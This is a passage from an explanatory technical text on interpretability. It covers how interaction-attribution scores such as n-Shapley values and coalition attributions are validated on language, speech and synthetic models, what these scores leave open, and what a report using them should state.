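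For language, the researchers took English Wikipedia text, cut each sentence to 50 tokens and replaced the tested tokens with padding. They measured how strongly pairs of tokens interacted in GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and in BERT, which predicts masked words. In both models, interactions were weaker when the two tokens were further apart and when the predicted word was further from the pair. The researchers therefore compared only pairs at similar distances. Otherwise, words in the same phrase might seem to interact strongly just because they are neighbours.

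They then counted the grammatical links between the two tokens, such as the link from an adjective to its noun. Wherever the correlation was statistically significant, pairs with fewer links between them interacted more strongly. The relationship was stronger in BERT. Together with the earlier result on idioms, this suggests that the measure reflects some real linguistic structure.

The speech experiment used wav2vec 2.0 and English recordings from volunteers, with silence in place of the masked sounds. According to phonetics, vowels should depend heavily on the consonants around them, because the mouth is still changing shape. The scores fit this prediction, with neighbouring stretches of sound interacting more at a boundary between a consonant and a vowel than at a boundary between two consonants. Consonants that speakers form with a more open mouth also tended to interact more with their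 neighbours, although "w" was an exception.

The speech result is the more convincing of the two because its direction was the one expected from established phonetics. An additional test on text shows how easily researchers can explain a result after seeing it. Pieces of the same word interacted less than other neighbouring tokens in English, German and Turkish, whereas words in the same idiom interacted more. The researchers suggest that this is because a missing word piece is easy to guess from the rest of the word. That may be right, but if both stronger and weaker interactions can count as signs that tokens form a unit, neither is much of a test. All these results are averages over many examples, so they do not show that a particular score for one sentence is correct.

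### Planting interactions with a known answer

A stricter test uses a model whose interactions researchers already know. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained models to perfect accuracy on artificial languages with known grammars. Some interaction methods recovered the grammatical rules, but only under specific configurations.

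Oh planted interactions in functions of eight numerical features, for example by adding 5x₃x₄ to a sum of single-feature effects. With the true function as the model, n-Shapley values of order 2 ranked the interacting pairs first every time. With random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on noisy data from these functions, 94–95% of the top-ranked pairs were correct. Some of the remaining errors may come from the models rather than the index, because a trained model can learn interactions that were absent from the original function. In a harder test with five interacting pairs among 10 to 100 features, the same index found about 80% of the interacting pairs.

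Finding the right pair does not reveal what kind of interaction it is. Oh's example has two features that are each "on" half of the time, independently of each other. One model outputs 1 if either is on, and the other outputs 1 only if both are:

| Model and input | v(∅) | First feature | Second feature | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both on | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| AND, only the first on | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

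The last three columns are dividends. The second feature makes the first unnecessary in the OR and blocks it from having any effect in the AND. In both cases the pair scores −0.25 and the first feature scores 0.25, so only the second feature's score distinguishes them. Oh's simplest classification rule, which used only the first feature's score and the pair's, never distinguished the two situations. Adding the sign of the second feature's score raised the rule's overall accuracy from about 50% to 91–94%. A report should therefore show the single scores next to each pair score.

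*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) plants interactions in real data instead. It studies how attributes of a persona, such as gender identity and sexual orientation, combine to affect a language model's answers. Its benchmark starts with real answers from three models, removes any interactions but keeps the effects of single attributes, and then shifts the answers for chosen combinations by a known amount. When no interaction has been planted, any interaction a method reports is a false positive.

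An analyst can test estimated subset scores by adding a known interaction to the recorded model outputs, without running the model again. For "Her acting never fails to impress", they could add 2 to every output where "acting" and "impress" are both present, then repeat the estimation. By linearity, the pair's dividend should rise by exactly 2 and no other dividend should change. If the estimate rises by only 0.5, the method is missing most of an interaction of that size. Exact calculations always pass, so this tests the estimation method and the number of outputs it uses, not the masking.

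### What the scores leave open

Subset scores that pass these checks still don't show how a model computes its output. Butler and colleagues distinguish between finding which combinations of inputs matter and finding how the model computes with them. The −4 for "not good" could come from a part of the network that detects the whole phrase, or from one that reverses any positive word after "not", and masking these two words can't show which.

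The scores also do not predict the effect of changing a feature by a small amount. They compare a feature's actual value with a masked one, so a score of 3 for income does not mean that one more unit of income adds 3. The scores do not show what causes an outcome in the world either. A score near zero shows that the model makes little use of a feature, but the feature may still be relevant to the outcome. In one of Oh's tests, one column was almost a copy of another, and boosted trees relied mainly on the original. Oh's method labelled the copy inactive in 72% of cases, although the copy contained nearly the same information about the outcome.

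### When a group's score differs from the sum of its members

The scores of the words in a phrase can add up to a different number than the phrase gets when it is masked as a single feature. In the earlier example where "take", "it" and "easy" contribute 3 only when all three are present, the Shapley values of "take" and "it" add up to 2, but the fused feature "take it" scores 1.5.

This happens because merging changes the number of shares. If a dividend belongs to a set of t features and g of them are in the group, those g together receive g/t of it. After merging, they count as one feature among t − g + 1 and receive 1/(t − g + 1). The two fractions differ only when the set contains at least two members of the group and at least one feature outside it. If all such sets have zero dividends, the merged score equals the sum.

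Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, define a third score, which counts only interactions that involve the whole group G. Using dividends alone, it is

Σ_{T ⊇ G} (|G|/|T|) · a(T)

The members' Shapley values also include shares of dividends that involve some of the group but not all of it, and these shares account for the whole difference. For the two phrases, the three methods give:

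| Method | "not good" as a group | "take it" within "take it easy" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the words' Shapley values | −2 | 2 |
| Group treated as one feature | −2 | 1.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues' score | −4 | 2 |

The −4 leaves out the words' individual dividends of −1 and 3, so the third score is unsuitable for measuring a phrase's total effect. If two words each add 1 and do not interact, their group scores 0, even though masking both lowers the output by 2.

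Zheng and colleagues also measure how far a group acts as a unit. They take the absolute size of every interaction that involves any of the group's members, weight it by the group's share, and calculate what fraction of the total comes from interactions that include the whole group. For "not good" this is 4/(4 + 1 + 3) = 0.5. In networks trained on functions with known interactions, the measure averaged 0.95 for groups that always acted together and 0.01 for groups that never did. In a BERT model for film reviews, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.74, while "rivaling blair", which splits the name "Blair Witch", scored 0.43. The tests on known functions are good evidence that the measure works as intended. There are only two film examples, and their AND-OR interactions may not be unique.

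### What to report with the scores

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use single-feature scores. Much of it applies to subset scores, which also require the index, the order and a count of what is missing. A report should state:

- Features: the model, the output it explains, and what counts as one feature, including any grouping or preselection.
- Masking: the fill-in values or the distribution they come from, the number of rows averaged, and whether the main scores survived a change of convention.
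- Index: its full name and formula, since different indices can give the same pair opposite signs.
- Order: the value of k, because the scores for the largest subsets change with it.
- Budget: the number of model evaluations, how the analyst chose the coalitions, and the random seeds.
- Error: the variation between repeated runs, and R² or another measure on new masks, with a description of those masks.
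- Omissions: how many subsets have no score, how many scores the report leaves out, and what the omitted scores add up to, both with their signs and in absolute value.

The report should give separate counts of the subsets that have no score and the scores it omits. With 20 features and k = 2, the index gives 210 scores, and the other 1,048,365 non-empty subsets have no score of their own. If the report prints only the ten largest scores, it omits 200. Omitted scores can cancel when added together, so the report should also give the sum of their absolute values.
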